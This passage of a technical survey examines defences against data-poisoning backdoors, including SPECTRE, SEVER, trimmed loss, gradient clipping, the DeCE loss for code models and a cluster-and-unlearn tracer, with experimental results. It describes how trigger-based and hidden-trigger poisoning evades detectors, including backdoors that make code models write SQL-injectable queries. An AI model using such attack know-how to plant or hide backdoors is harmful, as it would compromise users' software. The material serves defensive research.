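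Whitening rescales the data so that a chosen covariance becomes 1 in every direction. If the defender uses the covariance of the whole dataset, whitening removes the extra variance along B, so no direction stands out. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) states formally that the top direction is then no more likely to point at the poison than anywhere else. If the defender instead uses the covariance of the clean points, B has about four times the variance of A and becomes the top direction.

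The defender cannot compute the clean covariance without knowing which points are clean, but robust statistics can estimate it from the shape of the data. The variance along B is 4.0, so the standard deviation is 2, and the poisoned points lie 7.6 from the overall mean. A Gaussian with that standard deviation would put about one point in 14,000 that far out on that side, but 5% of the points are there. Hayase and colleagues used a robust estimator by Diakonikolas and colleagues that looks for such mismatches. It searches for a quadratic function of the coordinates whose values are more spread out than they would be for a Gaussian with the current covariance. It then removes the points with the most extreme values, recomputes the covariance and repeats until it finds no such function.

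### How SPECTRE works

SPECTRE puts this idea into the same train, filter and retrain procedure. For the class under suspicion, it works as follows.

1. Centre the representations and project them onto their top k singular vectors.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean points robustly.
3. Whiten all the points with these estimates.
4. Give each point a quantum entropy (QUE) score.
5. Remove the highest-scoring points, 1.5 times as many as the expected number of poisoned ones, and retrain.

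SPECTRE projects the representations to fewer dimensions because robust covariance estimation in d dimensions needs on the order of d²/ε² points. The representations had 4,096 dimensions, and each class had only 5,000 images. Even after projection to k = 50 dimensions, with ε = 5%, the formula gives a million points, ignoring constants. The theoretical guarantee therefore does not cover SPECTRE as Hayase and colleagues used it, and the evidence for the method comes from their experiments.

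The score in step 4 is

τ = h̃ᵀQh̃ / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖₂ − 1))

Here h̃ is the whitened representation of one example, Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened points, ‖Σ̃‖₂ is its top eigenvalue, I is the identity matrix and Tr(Q) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Q. The score is a weighted average of the point's squared distances from the centre along the eigenvectors of Σ̃, with more weight on directions with more variance. With α = 4, which Hayase and colleagues used throughout, the top direction gets e⁴, or about 55, times the weight of a direction with variance 1. A direction whose variance is halfway between the two gets e², or about 7, times that weight.

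At α = 0 all directions count equally and the score is the squared length divided by k. As α goes to infinity only the top direction counts, as in spectral signatures. Both extremes can fail. With 62 poisoned images and three trigger pixels, the poison stood out in only one direction, and the squared length gave that direction no more weight than the many irrelevant ones. Scoring by squared length missed 22 poisoned images, while α = 4 missed 5. With 500 poisoned images and one pixel, the poisoned images varied so much among themselves that the top direction was 36 degrees away from the line between the two means. Scoring along the top direction alone missed 118 images, while α = 4 missed none. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019), which introduced the score, explains that several directions matter because, if the clean variance is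 at most 1, outliers must cause the excess in any direction with a variance far above 1.

If k is too small, the projection may discard the direction in which the poison stands out. If it is too large, the projection includes directions where the clean data have many extreme values, which distort the robust estimate. Hayase and colleagues therefore run the filter with each candidate k, compute the covariance of the examples it keeps, whiten the whole class with that covariance and take the mean QUE score. They choose the k with the highest mean score, because if the filter removed the right examples, the covariance is close to that of the clean data and the poison stands out strongly, which raises the score. This removed 98% of the poison on average and 87% in the worst case, whereas a fixed k of 20 removed 77% on average and none in the worst case.

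They find the target class the same way, by running the search on every class and choosing the one with the highest score. This method picked the right class in every experiment where the attack succeeded more than a third of the time. Each of those experiments had exactly one poisoned class.

SPECTRE works only if the poison adds variance, relative to the clean data, in some direction within the top k, which need not be the direction of greatest variance. The clean data must also be close enough to Gaussian for the robust estimate to be right.

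### SPECTRE against the two older methods

Hayase and colleagues compared the three methods on several attacks, two of which were designed to be harder to detect. In the three-pixel attack, each poisoned image carries only one of three pixels, so the poison spreads over several directions. The attacker shows all three pixels at test time. In the label-consistent attack, the attacker takes images that belong to the target class, distorts them until they are hard to recognise and adds a patch to each corner, so the network learns to rely on the patches. The table shows how many poisoned images each method removed.

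| Attack | Poisoned images | Attack success, no defence | Removed by spectral signatures | Removed by activation clustering | Removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94% | 471 | 375 | 500 |
| One pixel | 125 | 63% | 0 | 11 | 122 |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99% | 147 | 204 | 486 |
| Faint stripes | 500 | 98% | 19 | 151 | 493 |
| Faint stripes | 125 | 91% | 0 | 16 | 123 |
| Label-consistent | 250 | 58% | 47 | 78 | 250 |

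After SPECTRE filtering and retraining, the pixel and stripe attacks in the table succeeded less than 1% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92.5% and 93.5%. SPECTRE missed very small attacks, finding none of the poisoned images when there were only 15, but attacks that small rarely succeeded.

The method found far fewer poisoned images without the robust covariance estimate. In the one-pixel attack with 125 poisoned images, it found none without whitening, 51 with ordinary whitening and 124 with robust whitening. Ordinary whitening finds some because an individual point can still lie unusually far from the centre even when no direction has extra variance. In a two-pattern version of the stripe attack, also with 125 poisoned images, the method found none without whitening or with ordinary whitening, and 124 with robust whitening.

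These comparisons favour SPECTRE in some respects. Hayase and colleagues gave every method the true number of poisoned images, which a real defender would have to guess, and SPECTRE uses that number in its robust estimate as well as in the final removal. They trained each poisoned model only once. Their version of activation clustering also differs slightly from the original. An oracle identified which of the two groups contained more poison, which is a large advantage, but the method then removed images from that group at random until it reached the quota. If the group was mostly clean, most of the removed images were clean too.

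The paper's appendix contains exceptions to its conclusion that the defence succeeded in every regime tested. Hayase and colleagues repeated the pixel attacks with nine other pairs of classes. Against single-pixel attacks, SPECTRE removed at least 118 of 125 poisoned images for every pair. Against the three-pixel attack with 125 images, it removed fewer than half for five of the nine pairs, and none or one for three of those five. One of those three relabelled dogs as cats, and the attack still succeeded 67% of the time after the defence had run. Even with 500 poisoned images, the attack that relabelled airplanes as trucks still succeeded 58% of the time. Hayase and colleagues suspect that for such pairs the network merges the clean and poisoned representations before the layer they examined. If so, the choice of layer matters, and the defender has no known poisoned examples on which to test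 it.

### Attacks that produce no clear signature

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) describes an attack that, unlike those above, tries to control where the poisoned examples end up among the model's representations. The attacker starts with an image of the target class and changes each pixel by at most 16 steps on a scale of 255, too little for a person to notice. These changes move the image's representation towards that of a source-class image with the trigger on it. The poisoned image has the right label and shows no trigger, but a model fine-tuned on such images still learns to associate the trigger with the target class.

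The researchers added 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones of the target class and trained the last layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier, to distinguish the source class from the target class. Averaged over ten random pairs of classes, accuracy on source images with the trigger was 43.7%, compared with 98.7% for a clean model. They then applied spectral signatures, specifying which class was poisoned and setting the method to remove 135 images. It removed no poisoned images for eight of the ten pairs, and 55 and 8 for the other two. Random removal would have caught about 15 each time.

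Saha and colleagues explain the failure by a lack of separation between the poisoned images and the clean target images. This is a little surprising because the attack deliberately pulls the poisoned images towards another class. Part of the reason may be that they retrained only the last layer. Tran and colleagues assume that training amplifies the trigger's signal in the representations, and layers that are kept fixed cannot amplify it. The attack became weaker when Saha and colleagues built it on an earlier layer and retrained three layers instead of one, with accuracy on triggered images rising from 50% to 65%. They did not report whether spectral signatures worked any better in that setting. The failure is still relevant in practice because fine-tuning only the last layer of a downloaded model is common.

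Later attacks have also escaped detection. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) describes a backdoor that lets the attacker choose any target class at the time of the attack. Spectral scores for 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned samples showed no clear gap between the two groups. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on distilled data, small synthetic datasets that stand in for much larger ones. Even with the search restricted to the true target class, SPECTRE could not separate poisoned from clean samples on CIFAR-10, and its results varied from dataset to dataset.

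Another difficulty is that a large public dataset may contain several attacks at once. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, tested seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and six on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, first separately and then together. Even when the attacks were tested separately, the defences were inconsistent. On CIFAR-10, spectral signatures reduced the success rate of a random-noise overlay from 100% to 2% but left that of a small corner patch at 89%. On GTSRB, they reduced the patch's success rate from 90% to under 1% but left the overlay's at 97%. Averaged over the separate attacks, spectral signatures reduced the success rate from 79% to 22% on CIFAR-10 and from 74% to 51% on GTSRB. Activation clustering reduced it only to 66% and 60%, respectively.

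Spectral signatures was the best of the six existing defences on CIFAR-10 when all the attacks were present, but three attacks still succeeded almost every time. It failed on the traffic signs. These results may be partly due to the limit on how much data the method removed, because each attack had its own target class. Alex and colleagues had it discard 15% of the data, and they ran each defence with default settings that its designers had chosen for one attack at a time. Their own defence compares how the loss on each example changes during training, and does not use representations. It reduced the average success rate to 8% and 10% on the two datasets, but it discards 40% of the training data and needs 250 examples known to be clean.

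Attack designers now routinely test their attacks against spectral signatures. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack Against Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) presents an attack on classifiers that run as quantum circuits, with a trigger that changes for each input. On MNIST, a clean reference sample had an outlier score of 0.122. Three attacks with fixed triggers scored between 0.168 and 0.288, high enough for a defender to set a threshold that separates them from clean data. The new attack scored 0.101, slightly below the clean sample, so a filter that removes the highest scores would discard clean examples first.

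## Robust estimation during training

An attacker who hides poisoned examples among clean ones in a model's representations, as in the hidden trigger attack, still has to change the model's parameters. A training example changes them through its gradient, a vector of the rates at which the loss on that example changes with each parameter. Training repeatedly moves the parameters against the average gradient. Robust training methods look for examples with overly large gradients or losses, and remove them or limit their effect.

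### SEVER: filtering by gradients

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, applied the filter from robust mean estimation to gradients. Their method, SEVER, works with any ordinary training procedure:

1. Train the model on all the data.
2. Compute each example's gradient at the trained parameters and subtract the average gradient.
3. Stack the results into a matrix with one row per example and one column per parameter, and score each row by its squared projection onto the top right singular vector, v, as spectral signatures does with representations.
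4. If the scores add up to less than a set limit, stop. Otherwise, draw a random cut-off between zero and the highest score and remove every example that reaches it.
5. Retrain on the remaining examples and return to step 2.

At the end of training, the average gradient over all the data is close to zero. If the clean examples alone still have an average gradient g, the poisoned ones must cancel it. At ε = 1%, their average gradient must be 99 times as long as g and point in the opposite direction. As with a shifted mean, this inflates the variance along g. If the filter finds no direction with a variance much above σ², ‖g‖ is at most about σ√ε.

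The theorem assumes that, at every setting of the parameters, the clean examples' gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction and an average within σ√ε of the true average. With probability at least 9/10, SEVER then returns parameters at which the true loss has a gradient of order σ√ε, plus any error left by the training procedure. The number of parameters, d, does not affect this error, but the required sample size grows roughly as d/ε. A small gradient means that the loss is close to its minimum if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), but for a neural network it means only that the loss is nearly flat at those parameters.

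In their experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues removed a fixed share of the highest-scoring examples in each round. One task used linear regression on 410 features to predict protein activity for drug discovery. They added 10% outliers, designed to drive all the coefficients to zero while escaping detection by simpler tests. SEVER's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 on clean data. Most of the alternatives, which included removing the examples with the highest loss or the largest gradients, did worse than removing nothing. These methods discarded mainly clean points, which increased the influence of the outliers.

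The other task was to train a spam filter on 4,137 emails. With 1% outliers, SEVER's worst error rate over all the attacks was 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the alternatives and 3% on clean data. With 3% outliers, this rose to 13.5%. In six of the 48 attacks, some outliers had zero gradient because the model classified them correctly, and SEVER could detect them only after removing others. A third round of filtering reduced the error to at most 7.4% in all six. Both tasks tested attacks that raise the overall error, not backdoors, and the researchers used the true ε to decide how much data to remove.

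### Trimmed loss: keeping what fits

Training with a trimmed loss seeks the model parameters and the subset, containing a fixed share of the data, that together give the lowest total loss. Finding the best subset exactly is intractable even for linear regression. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, therefore alternate between selecting the examples with the lowest current loss and retraining on them.

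An example with ten points shows when dropping the worst-fitting point works. Nine clean points have x = 1, 2, …, 9 and y = x. The model is a line through the origin, y = wx, so the correct slope is 1. The attacker adds a point at x = 10, y = 0. Least squares on all ten points gives a slope of 0.74, and the line misses the poisoned point by 7.4 but no clean point by more than 2.4. Dropping the worst-fitting point therefore removes the poison, and the next fit has a slope of exactly 1.

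If the attacker moves the poisoned point to x = 100, the slope falls to 0.03. The line misses the poisoned point by only 2.8, but misses the clean point at x = 9 by 8.8. Trimming drops that clean point, and further rounds drop it again. SEVER would catch the poisoned point, because the size of a point's gradient here is its error times x. That is 277 for the poisoned point and at most 79 for any clean one.

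Both methods fail with a more flexible model. Suppose the poisoned point is back at x = 10 and the model has a second input, z, which is 1 for that point and 0 for the others, like a trigger. The model y = wx + bz fits all ten points exactly with w = 1 and b = −10. It is right for ordinary inputs but wrong by 10 whenever the trigger is present. Every point's loss and gradient are zero, so neither trimming nor SEVER can distinguish the poisoned point from the others. If the clean points had a little measurement noise, the poisoned point would have the lowest loss.

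The defender may still be able to catch the poison early in training. Starting from w = b = 0, gradient descent quickly brings the slope to about 0.74 but takes hundreds of times longer to learn b. If training stops in between, the poisoned point still has by far the highest loss. With a stronger trigger signal, z = 100, the defender can't catch the poison this way, because the loss on the poisoned point stays below that of every clean point throughout training.

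Trimming has worked well on regression. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) introduced a version called TRIM and reported errors within 1% of those of an unpoisoned model for every attack, model and dataset tested. But *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) found that TRIM depends heavily on a correct estimate of the poisoning rate. TRIM leaves poison in the data if the estimate is too low and removes useful clean points if it is too high. Shen and Sanghavi proved that their method at least halves its distance to the true linear model in each round, apart from an error due to noise. They assume that the attacker changes only the outputs, so their proof does not cover the point at x = 100.

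Results for backdoors in neural networks conflict. Shen and Sanghavi planted backdoors in CIFAR-10 by adding small marks to some images. The number of marked images was 5% of the size of the target class. They kept 98% of the data in each round and stopped the first four rounds of training early. The success rates of the four attacks they reported fell from over 96% to at most 1.3%, with ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. Without early stopping, the defence performed poorly.

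*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) reported the opposite order of learning. In nine attacks on image classifiers, the loss on poisoned examples fell much faster than the loss on clean ones during the first few epochs (passes through the training data). A trimmed loss would then keep the poison and discard difficult clean images. *BackdoorBench* (2024) found the same pattern in most cases, with exceptions among BadNets attacks. Both papers found that models learn the poison faster at higher poisoning rates. This may partly explain the conflict with Shen and Sanghavi, who poisoned only about 0.5% of their training images. A defender who doesn't know the attack cannot tell in advance whether the poison will have high or low loss.

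### Clipping gradients and adding noise

A third approach keeps every example but limits how far each can move the model. Its usual form is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), a training method designed to protect the privacy of individual records. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) sets out the standard steps. For each example in a batch, the method computes the gradient g and shortens it if it is longer than a limit C:

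ḡ = g / max(1, ‖g‖/C)

It then sums the shortened gradients, adds Gaussian noise in proportion to C, and divides by the number of examples in the batch.

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, used DP-SGD against poisoning because they had found that poisoned gradients tend to be longer than clean ones and to point in different directions. They tested an attack that makes a model misclassify one chosen input after retraining on a single poisoned example. On shopping records, clipping gradients without adding noise reduced the attack's success rate from 47% to 9%, and the model lost less than a tenth of its original accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rate from 50% to 21%, but the model lost 48% of its original accuracy. A setting that also added noise gave about the same protection on CIFAR-10,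 with an accuracy loss of 15%.

Clipping was much less effective when the attacker could use several poisoned examples. On the shopping records, the attack succeeded at least 94% of the time at every clipping limit, although the average number of poisoned examples it needed rose from 1.1 to 5.4. Strong noise reduced the success rate to 7%, but it also cut the model's accuracy by three quarters. Hong and colleagues explain that several short gradients pointing the same way still add up to a large change. In the ten-point example, only the poisoned point affects b, so clipping slows the change in b, but enough training still brings it to −10.

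Results on larger models are mixed. *Amulet* (2025) reports that DP-SGD suppressed a backdoor planted with 67 records in a model with three billion parameters. Accuracy fell from a baseline of 95.8% by up to 7.6 percentage points at a strict privacy setting and up to 2.0 at a looser one. The protection weakens as the number of poisoned records grows. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025), a study of privacy attacks, found that clipping and noise made language models significantly less useful even when the noise was small.

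### The demands of language-model fine-tuning

SEVER is hard to apply at this scale because its matrix has a column for every parameter. In the 350-million-parameter version of CodeGen, one gradient takes 1.4 gigabytes at four bytes per number, so storing gradients for all 80,020 files in the jinja2 case would take about 112 terabytes. A defender could recompute the gradients whenever the search for v needs them, but this takes several extra passes through the data in every round. Using only some of the parameters would take less memory and computation, but could miss poison that acts through the others. Clipping needs gradients only for the current batch, and trimming needs one loss value per file.

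The theorem would not help much even with unlimited memory. With 350 million parameters and a poisoning rate of 0.025%, it needs d/ε = 1.4 trillion examples, leaving out constants and the variance. More importantly, it guarantees only a small gradient on clean data, and a backdoored model can also have one once it has finished learning ordinary code.

Trimming has a different problem with code, because a poisoned file may differ from a normal one in only a few tokens. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 1, and the attacker replaces five of them with unsafe code that has a loss of 8 per token. The file's average loss rises only to 1.035, and many rare but harmless files would have a higher loss. A defender who trimmed 2% of the jinja2 corpus, as Shen and Sanghavi did with images, would remove about 1,600 files, of which at most 20 could be poisoned.

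Rare files also cause problems for the other two methods. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that gradients on real data often vary widely in a few directions, which violates SEVER's main assumption. Clipping reduces the influence of any example with a large gradient, including a clean one. *Amulet* cites earlier work in which private training made models more vulnerable than undefended ones, because privacy and poisoning both reduced accuracy on the same records.

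### Robust training on code models

A brief search of preprints from 2024 to 2026 found no test of SEVER, trimmed loss or per-example clipping on a code generation model, although such tests may exist. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) still lists SEVER and trimmed loss among training-time defences. The closest match the search found was DeCE (Deceptive Cross-Entropy), a modified loss function from Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss*.

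Ordinary training uses the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the token in the training data. DeCE replaces p with

αᵗp + (1 − αᵗ)

where t is the number of the epoch and α is slightly below 1. (The full method also smooths the target probabilities slightly, to keep training from stalling.) With α = 0.99, the loss on a token at epoch 20 cannot exceed 1.7, however unlikely the model finds it.

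Yang and colleagues attribute backdoors to the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to p, the probability the model assigns to the target token. This derivative is −1/p, so its magnitude grows without limit as p approaches zero. The explanation is incomplete because the model computes p from a raw score, and the derivative of that step contains a factor of p that cancels the 1/p. The gradient with respect to the score therefore never exceeds 1 in magnitude. DeCE greatly reduces this gradient when p is very small. At epoch 20, its magnitude falls from about 1 to 0.0045 for a token with p = 0.001, but only from 0.5 to 0.35 for one with p = 0.5. DeCE thus works like gentle trimming of single tokens, which avoids the problem of averaging over a long file.

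The defence also relies on the model assigning low probability to the poisoned tokens at first. Yang and colleagues saw signs of this when they fine-tuned code models on poisoned data. In one experiment, the attack had little effect early on, then reached a success rate of nearly 90% by the third epoch.

The main code generation tests of DeCE, a modified loss, used datasets with 1,600 training pairs, each consisting of an English description and a program containing a database query. The researchers poisoned 5% of the pairs by adding a trigger to the description and making the query open to SQL injection, in which an attacker's input changes the query. With a single inserted "bb" as the trigger, the poisoning succeeded 90% of the time on both the 350-million-parameter CodeGen and the seven-billion-parameter CodeLlama. DeCE reduced both rates to zero. On the same CodeGen model, two other modified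 losses left success rates of 3% and 92%.

DeCE usually reduced code quality only slightly. On a larger dataset of 15,800 pairs, CodeLlama trained with DeCE solved 31.7% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test, at the first attempt, compared with 32.9% for a model trained on clean data. DeCE also reduced the attack's success rate on that test from 63% to 1%, although the paper gives different poisoning rates in different places (1%, 5% and 10%). Quality fell more for CodeT5, a smaller model, whose score for similarity to the reference programs dropped from 80.0 to 73.6 on one dataset.

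These tests do not show how DeCE would perform in the jinja2 case, where the poisoning rate was 0.025%, 200 times lower than in the main tests. They also covered only attacks that used triggers. A triggerless attack can teach the model insecure code that programmers often write anyway. The model may already give such code a fairly high probability, in which case DeCE would hardly weaken the poison. Yang and colleagues suggest that an attacker who knew about DeCE could add more poisoned examples so that the model learned them earlier, but they did not test this.

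*Securing Code Understanding* (2026) tested DeCE and other defences on natural backdoors, which are trigger-like weaknesses that nobody planted in the code model. Most of the defences did not help consistently across tasks and models.

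## Tracing an attack by clustering and unlearning

Filters and robust training have to deal with an attack that nobody has seen yet. The tracer that Shan and colleagues published in 2022 starts later, with the trained model, its full training set and one attack event, which for a classifier means an input xₐ and the wrong label yₐ that the model gave it. The tracer works by elimination. It splits the training set in two and checks whether the attack still works without one of the parts. If it does, the tracer clears that part and splits the rest again. The steps are:

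1. Map every training example to a vector that estimates its effect on the model's parameters.
2. Split the examples still under suspicion into two clusters with mini-batch k-means, a version of k-means that processes the data in small batches and so copes with millions of examples.
3. Make the model unlearn one of the clusters, so that it approximates a model trained without those examples.
4. Compare the loss on the attack event before and after. If it has not risen, mark the cluster innocent and set it aside.
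5. If it has risen, test the other cluster in the same way.
6. Return to step 2 with the examples that remain. Stop when the tracer can clear neither cluster, and flag everything that is left.

### Mapping examples by their effect on the model

To measure the effect of one example exactly, an investigator would train the model again without it and compare the parameters. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 this would take 50,000 training runs, and the randomness of training would blur the differences. Shan and colleagues compute a gradient instead:

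∇θ ℓ(F(x), NULL)

Here F is the trained model, ℓ is the cross-entropy loss and θ stands for the parameters of the model's classification layer. This is the last layer, which turns a representation into a score for each class. NULL is an artificial label that gives every class the same probability, as if the model had learned nothing about x. The gradient therefore indicates how the parameters would have to change for the model to forget x.

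SEVER had a problem with examples the model already fits well, because their ordinary gradients are close to zero. The NULL label avoids this problem. The gradient towards NULL stays large for these examples because the model's confident output is far from the uniform output that NULL represents.

If the classification layer is a single linear layer, as in the CIFAR-10 network, the gradient of its weights is

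(p − u)hᵀ

where h is the example's representation, p is the list of probabilities that the model gives to the classes, and u is the uniform list. Two examples are close together on this map if the model gives them the same answer and also represents them in a similar way. A stop sign with a sticker, which a backdoored model classifies as a speed limit sign, has the same p as a clean speed limit sign but a different h. It differs from a clean stop sign in p.

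In the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, the mapped poisoned images were on average 0.65 from the centre of the clean images and 0.19 from their own centre, on a normalised scale. For large models, Shan and colleagues sped up the computation by using a random 1% of the classification layer's weights. Using 0.1% or 5% instead changed precision and recall by at most 0.2 percentage points on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

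### Testing a cluster against the attack event

Existing unlearning methods came from privacy law, under which people can ask a company to remove their data from a model. These methods offer provable guarantees, but they are slow and get worse as the number of examples to remove grows. A tracer may have to remove half the training set. Shan and colleagues therefore settle for an approximation, which they call functional unlearning. Let S be the full training set and S₁ the cluster under test. Starting from the original model, they fine-tune the parameters to minimise

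Σ ℓ(F(x), NULL) over the examples in S₁ + Σ ℓ(F(x), y) over the examples in S but not in S₁

The left-hand sum pushes the model towards a uniform output on the cluster, and the right-hand sum preserves its behaviour on everything else. S always includes the clusters that the tracer has already cleared, so every test involves the whole training set.

Let F⁻ be the model after unlearning. The cluster counts as innocent if

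ℓ(F(xₐ), yₐ) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(xₐ), yₐ)

The loss here measures how badly the model predicts the attacker's label, so a low loss means a strong attack. If the inequality holds, the attack is at least as strong without the cluster, so the cluster is considered benign.

A lower loss means higher confidence, so the inequality describes the case in which removing the cluster does not decrease the attack's confidence. Shan and colleagues confusingly introduce it as the case in which removal "does not increase the attack confidence level". A few lines earlier, though, they write that confidence should not degrade when innocent data is missing, which agrees with the inequality. Their measurements, shown in the table below, confirm this reading. The percentages are the probabilities of the attacker's label that correspond to each average loss.

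| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Original model | After unlearning an innocent cluster | After unlearning the poisoned cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.09 (91%) | 0.02 (98%) | 6.91 (0.1%) |
| Bullseye Polytope | 0.61 (54%) | 0.39 (68%) | 8.81 (0.01%) |

Unlearning innocent data strengthened the attack slightly, and unlearning the poison destroyed it. The inequality is therefore right as printed, but "increase" in the sentence introducing it should be "decrease".

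The values in the last column are higher than expected from unlearning alone. A model that gave all ten classes equal probability on the attack event would have a loss of ln 10, or 2.3. A loss of 6.91 means the model had become confident in some other answer, presumably the correct one, probably because the training objective still included clean images.

### What the clusters have to achieve

Activation clustering works only if the poisoned examples form their own cluster. By the earlier estimate, this would take a distance of about 80 standard deviations at a poisoning rate of 0.01%. The tracer can work with a much smaller distance because each split only has to keep the poisoned examples together, along with any number of clean ones, which later rounds can remove.

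Each round also makes the next one easier by raising the poisoned share of the remaining data. If a tenth of the data is poisoned and every round clears half of what remains, that share rises from 10% to 20%, 40% and 80%. About 3.3 halvings would leave only the poison, and the tracer took 3.2 rounds on average for BadNets on CIFAR-10. For Bullseye Polytope, with a poisoning rate of 0.01%, it took 10.7 rounds. Shan and colleagues attribute the extra rounds to less distinct clusters, since these poisoned images lay in the gaps between groups of clean ones. The poisoning rate could explain them just as well, because reducing 50,000 images to 5 takes about 13 halvings. Isolating the 20 poisoned files in the jinja2 case would take about 12.

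The method can fail when a split divides the poison. Suppose half of the BadNets images end up in each cluster and the model treats all images with the trigger alike. Unlearning one cluster then trains the model to give the attacker's label a probability of 10% on half of these images and 100% on the other half. The best compromise is 55%, which gives a loss of 0.6, well above the original 0.09, so the tracer would clear neither cluster. If this happened in the first round, it would conclude that no poison was involved.

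A few stray poisoned examples cause a different error. If only 5% of the poison is in the cluster under test, the same reasoning gives a loss of about 0.05, which is below 0.09, so the tracer clears the cluster and never examines those examples again. Shan and colleagues write that in practice the cleared clusters contained only clean data. That cannot be strictly true, because their recall was below 100% and the tracer misses a poisoned example only when it clears the cluster containing it.

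### The argument for the test

An appendix to the paper gives a theoretical reason to expect that the loss will fall when clean data is removed. Training on a mixture is a compromise. With a poisoning rate of ε, the best model F minimises

(1 − ε) × L_clean(F) + ε × L_poison(F)

where L_clean is the average loss on clean inputs and L_poison is the average loss on attack inputs with the attacker's label. Removing a cluster changes the poisoning rate to ε′ and the best model to F⁻. Each model is at least as good as the other at its own compromise. Writing down these two facts and combining them so that the clean losses cancel gives

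(ε′ − ε) × (L_poison(F) − L_poison(F⁻)) ≥ 0

If the loss on attack inputs has fallen, the right-hand bracket is positive, so ε′ cannot be smaller than ε. The remaining data is then at least as heavily poisoned as the full dataset, so the removed cluster was no more heavily poisoned than the rest. The proof does not require the loss to have any particular shape.

A cluster can pass and still contain some poison, as long as it has less than its share, which fits the example of the stray images. The theorem also includes the case where the loss stays exactly the same, but the product is then zero whatever ε′ is, so nothing about the cluster can be inferred from the inequality.

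That case may matter for language models. The argument assumes that an attack's strength depends on the poisoned share of the data. If it depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, as Souly and colleagues found, then removing clean data may hardly change the loss on the attack event, and small random variations in fine-tuning could decide whether a cluster passes. The difference was clear in the image experiments.

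Another theorem covers models trained on a finite sample with stochastic gradient descent, but it assumes a convex loss, which neural networks do not have. Under this theorem, an investigator can be sure that the remaining data is more heavily poisoned only if the loss falls by more than a certain margin, which depends on the training error and grows as ε′ gets closer to ε. The investigator knows neither rate. Both theorems concern the average loss over all attack inputs and models trained without the cluster, whereas the tracer has only a single event and approximate unlearning. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only one event and rely on their experiments to show that it is enough.

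### Results on images and malware

The experiments covered five datasets and six attacks, in nine combinations. The datasets were CIFAR-10, ImageNet, VGGFace (2.6 million photographs of 2,622 people), Wenger Face (762 training photographs of ten people, some wearing objects that serve as triggers) and EMBER (600,000 Windows programs, each described by 2,351 numbers).

Three of the attacks were dirty-label backdoors. BadNets used a yellow square as its trigger, Trojan used a pattern optimised to affect the network strongly, and the physical backdoor used a real pair of glasses. The others were clean-label. Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew use no trigger and work by slightly changing training images. The malware backdoor makes a classifier misclassify malicious programs as harmless.

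For each combination, Shan and colleagues created ten versions of the attack with different target labels and traced 100 successful attack events from each, or 1,000 in all.

| Attack | Dataset | Poisoning rate | Precision | Recall | Minutes per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| BadNets | ImageNet | 10% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
| Trojan | VGGFace | 10% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
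| Physical backdoor | Wenger Face | 10% | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Bullseye Polytope | CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| Bullseye Polytope | ImageNet | 0.01% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 202 |
| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 |
| Witches' Brew | ImageNet | 1% | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 |
| Malware backdoor | EMBER | 1% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

The most impressive result is for Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10, where 5 of the 50,000 images were poisoned (0.01%), a lower rate than in the jinja2 case. The tracer usually found all five, with a precision of 98.4%, or roughly one wrongly flagged image in every dozen traces. However, the setting favoured the attack. It works well only if the attacker knows the victim's feature extractor, the part of the network that computes the representations, so Shan and colleagues gave the victim one already trained on clean data.

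High precision can still leave many false positives when there is a lot of poison. On ImageNet, the BadNets attack used about 128,000 poisoned images, so at 99.1% precision the tracer also flagged over 1,000 clean images.

The times are for a single Titan X graphics card and 12 processors. Clustering takes most of the time (83% for VGGFace) and is easy to divide among machines. With five machines, the VGGFace trace took 50 minutes instead of 209, which is usually fast enough for an investigation after an incident.

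The recall figures are more informative when one looks at what the tracer missed. It found the smallest share of the poison in the triggerless attacks and the physical backdoor. Shan and colleagues suspected that the missed images had contributed little to the attack. For the physical backdoor, they removed exactly those images and repeated the attack, and its success rate fell by only 0.08%. Removing the same number of poisoned images at random reduced it by 1.02%. (With 762 training images, the missed ones numbered only about two per trace.)

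They also varied how much the Bullseye Polytope attacker could alter each image. With the smallest changes, the attack succeeded 29% of the time and the tracer's recall was 94.9%. With the largest, the attack succeeded 98% of the time and recall rose to 99.4%. The tracer therefore finds more of the poison when the attack works better, but someone whose poison had little effect may escape detection.

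### Poisoning as a group effect

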